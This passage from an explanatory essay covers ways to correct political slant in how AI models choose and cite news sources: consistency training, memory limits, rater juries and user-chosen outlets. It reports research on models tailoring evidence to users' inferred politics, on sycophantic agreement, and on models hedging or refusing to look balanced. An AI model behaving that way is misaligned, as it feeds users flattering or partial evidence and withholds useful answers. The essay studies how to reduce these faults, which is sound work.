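Consistency training can increase sycophancy. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven methods on 108 models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. Depending on the method, sycophancy fell in only 12–42% of runs. Irpan and colleagues got better results, perhaps because they started with ordinary models that usually answered well without the cue. Africa and Mani argue that this kind of training tends to suppress unstable faults and strengthen stable ones. It might therefore strengthen a default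 slant, which is very stable because it appears whoever is asking.

*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) describes the general method as picking one version of the input as a reference and training the model to behave the same way on the others. Instead of using the model's own answer to the reference version as the target, a developer could first correct the list in that answer, then train the model to give the corrected list to everyone.

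*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to make that correction. The researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B to treat left-wing and right-wing topics, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights, alike. For each training topic, an AI model wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning example, and an AI judge gave the highest reward to answers midway between them. Consistency of tone rose from 21% to 62%.

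The judge also scored helpfulness, because a model can look balanced by hedging or refusing. A system trained only for balanced citations might similarly cite nothing but wire services.

Phan and colleagues did not measure which outlets the model cited or vary who was asking. They warn that a model will learn any imbalance in the examples as its definition of balance. For example, if the left example in a pair of source lists averaged −0.3 and the right one +0.9, the model would treat +0.3 as balanced.

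### Limiting memory

A developer can also keep memories of the user out of the steps where politics might affect which sources the model cites. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) shows how readily models overuse these memories. Its 1,700 questions test whether a model brings up personal details needlessly, agrees with the user too much or keeps repeating the same memories. Adding memory lowered the score of every model tested, by 26% to 61%.

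Part of the problem was that the memory systems retrieved notes even when none was relevant. The models then gave more than twice as much attention to the notes as to the question, after adjusting for length. On questions unrelated to the user's interests, GPT-4o mini scored nearly 100 without memory and 38 with one of the memory systems.

Hu and colleagues tried five remedies, such as having the model check each memory's relevance or compress the notes before answering. The strongest remedies improved the scores by up to 20%, but some of them lowered performance by up to 8.5% on a separate test of useful recall. Others preserved recall but improved the scores by at most 6.7%. The benchmark doesn't cover politics or citations.

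Bhattacharjee and colleagues similarly suggest leaving out user profiles when a task calls for factual correction. In their tests, a profile placed just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points, but the rise was 2.4 points when a long conversation about science and mathematics came in between. Conversations that revealed a user's personality also increased agreement without any profile, so deleting stored profiles may not be enough.

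For citations, the safest arrangement would be to search and choose sources before giving the model any memories, then use the memories only to write the answer. WebGPT already separated browsing from writing. But some memories improve a search. For example, a search for the minimum wage that applies to a user has to include the state they live in.

A developer could let the system use such facts and block political ones, but the two aren't always easy to separate, because a note about a gun club or a favorite podcast can also reveal someone's politics. A reasonable test is whether the system would answer the question incorrectly without the memory. Like consistency training, blocking memory returns every user to the default list, even if that list is slanted.

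### What each remedy does to the other pattern

The table shows how these remedies interact in the two-answer model. Its results are calculated, not measured. They use the same preferences, β (0.2) and even starting odds as before. Unless the table states otherwise, the reward model receives a cue that is correct 80% of the time.

| Raters and remedy | Left-cited answers, Democratic cue | Left-cited answers, Republican cue | Average |
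|---|---|---|---|
| All Democrats | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 70% Democrats | 97% | 40% | 68% |
| 50% Democrats | 93% | 17% | 55% |
| 70% Democrats, cue removed | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| 50% Democrats, cue removed | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Separate reward model for each party | 99% | 4% | 51% |
| Fixed jury, half from each party | 62% | 62% | 62% |

If a company with only Democratic raters hired Republicans until they made up half the pool, the average would fall from 99% to 55%, but the gap between the two groups of users would grow from zero to 76 percentage points. An auditor who looked only at the average would call this a success. If the cue were always correct, reducing the share of Democrats in the pool from 70% to 50% would change nothing for either group.

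Removing the political cue while the rater pool is still 70% Democratic makes the answers skew further left overall. The share of answers citing left-leaning sources rises from 40% to 87% for users whose cue was Republican, and from 68% to 87% on average. The developer also has to rebalance the rater pool, and even then the share is 62%.

Fitting a reward model to each user avoids imposing one taste on everyone, but it builds in tailoring answers to the user. Poddar and colleagues (2024) developed a method that infers a short numerical description of a user from a few of their past choices, then scores answers for that user. It predicted the choices of simulated users with conflicting tastes better than a single shared reward model did. Later methods describe each user as a blend of a few common tastes. If such a model learned the preferences in this example and scored answers for the person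 asking, it would produce the 99% and 4% in the table.

A developer can instead use the same predictions to estimate what a fixed jury would prefer, whoever the user is. The model then predicts 70% for the Democratic jurors and 35% for the Republican ones, and averages them to 52.5% for every user. The cue no longer matters because each rater's party is given, so the model doesn't have to infer it. Cross-party scoring works for the same reason, as long as each answer's score includes both parties.

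This works only if some raters judge questions that sound like the other party's. Otherwise, the model can't separate the effect of the rater from that of the question. The raters must also choose by their own taste. If they try to guess what each user would want, the jury's verdict will change with the cue and the tailoring will remain.

### Outlets that users choose

There is a reasonable case for some tailoring, because a citation has to convince the reader as well as support the claim. A conservative who distrusts CNN may dismiss its accurate report of the employment figures but accept the same figures from the *Wall Street Journal*. If both outlets report them correctly, citing the *Journal* doesn't make the answer less accurate.

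The evidence that people need a friendly source to believe an answer is weaker than this suggests. In the experiment by He and colleagues, correct fact-checks generally worked whichever chatbot gave them. Tailoring can also change what evidence users see, as well as who presents it. If the conservative's sources discuss only job losses and the liberal's discuss only poverty, each user gets only part of the evidence.

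A system could keep the benefit and avoid most of the harm by selecting its claims and main evidence without using the user's politics. Where several outlets support a claim equally well, it could cite one the user has chosen. In a paired test, both users should get the same claims, even if some of the outlets differ. Nobody has tested this design.

Tailoring works best if users choose the outlets themselves. With Google's Preferred Sources, introduced in 2025, people select outlets they want to see more often in the Top Stories section of search results, and other outlets still appear. Users know what they selected and can change it. A user's party is a much poorer guide to which outlets they trust. In the Pew survey, 56% of Republicans trusted Fox News, so a system that assumed a Republican trusts it would be wrong more than four times in ten.

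A remark stored in memory falls between the two. A user who mentioned enjoying Fox News has expressed a preference, but may not want it applied to a question about election fraud. Naming a publisher had the largest effect in Hagar's experiment, so a system should ask the user before treating such a remark as a standing instruction.

*Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* argues that AI systems should let users choose a political perspective rather than quietly infer one. It includes a prototype that gives a neutral answer first, then offers a menu of political perspectives. The essay also considers showing several perspectives side by side, or having users choose one in advance. People may ignore the menu, find several answers tiresome, or forget what they chose. The author, who discloses consulting income from Meta, presents no data on which design leaves users best informed.

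### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

In the Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior, OpenAI asks its models to take an objective point of view by default. On contested topics, they should describe the significant views fairly, especially those that reliable sources support. The facts in an answer shouldn't depend on how the user phrased the question, and a model shouldn't change its position just to agree with someone.

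Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to serve people across political divides. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms and generally not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. Anthropic adds that this doesn't justify false balance where the evidence is clear.

Both policies count against citing different evidence to Democrats and Republicans, but they help less with a default slant. A list that leans left because the most reliable sources on a topic do would be consistent with either policy, but the same reason could be used to defend a list that is actually slanted. A developer needs a stated reference mix to tell the two apart.

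### Matching the remedy to the cause

Several remedies give every user the default list again, so a developer should usually correct that list before making the system treat all users alike. The table gives a first remedy for each cause and the measurements to repeat afterwards.

| Cause | First remedy | Evidence for the remedy | What to measure again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided rater pool | Score answers with a fixed jury from both parties | Tested on toxic comments; calculated for sources | Default slant, then the paired test |
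| Preference for outlet names | Hide names, or show reliability ratings instead | Hiding names tested on citations; reliability ratings untested | Default slant and share of unreliable sources |
| Preferences from the base model | Train toward a corrected list of sources | A similar method tested on tone, not sources | Default slant with fixed search results, then the paired test |
| Slanted search results | Retrieve pages from more outlets | Untested | Lean of the retrieved pages, then the paired test, since hidden tailoring may appear |
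| Reward model that responds to the user's politics | Use a fixed jury, or remove the cue and rebalance the raters | Calculated | Score gap under each cue, then the default slant |
| Finished model that responds to the user's politics | Correct the default list, then use consistency training | Tested on sycophancy, with mixed results | Paired test and default slant |
| Memory that affects searches or the choice of sources | Keep political memories out of both steps | Memory filters tested on general overuse, not politics | Paired test with live search, default slant and useful recall |
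| Outlets the user has chosen | Keep the choice visible and easy to change | Untested | Whether the claims and main evidence stay the same |
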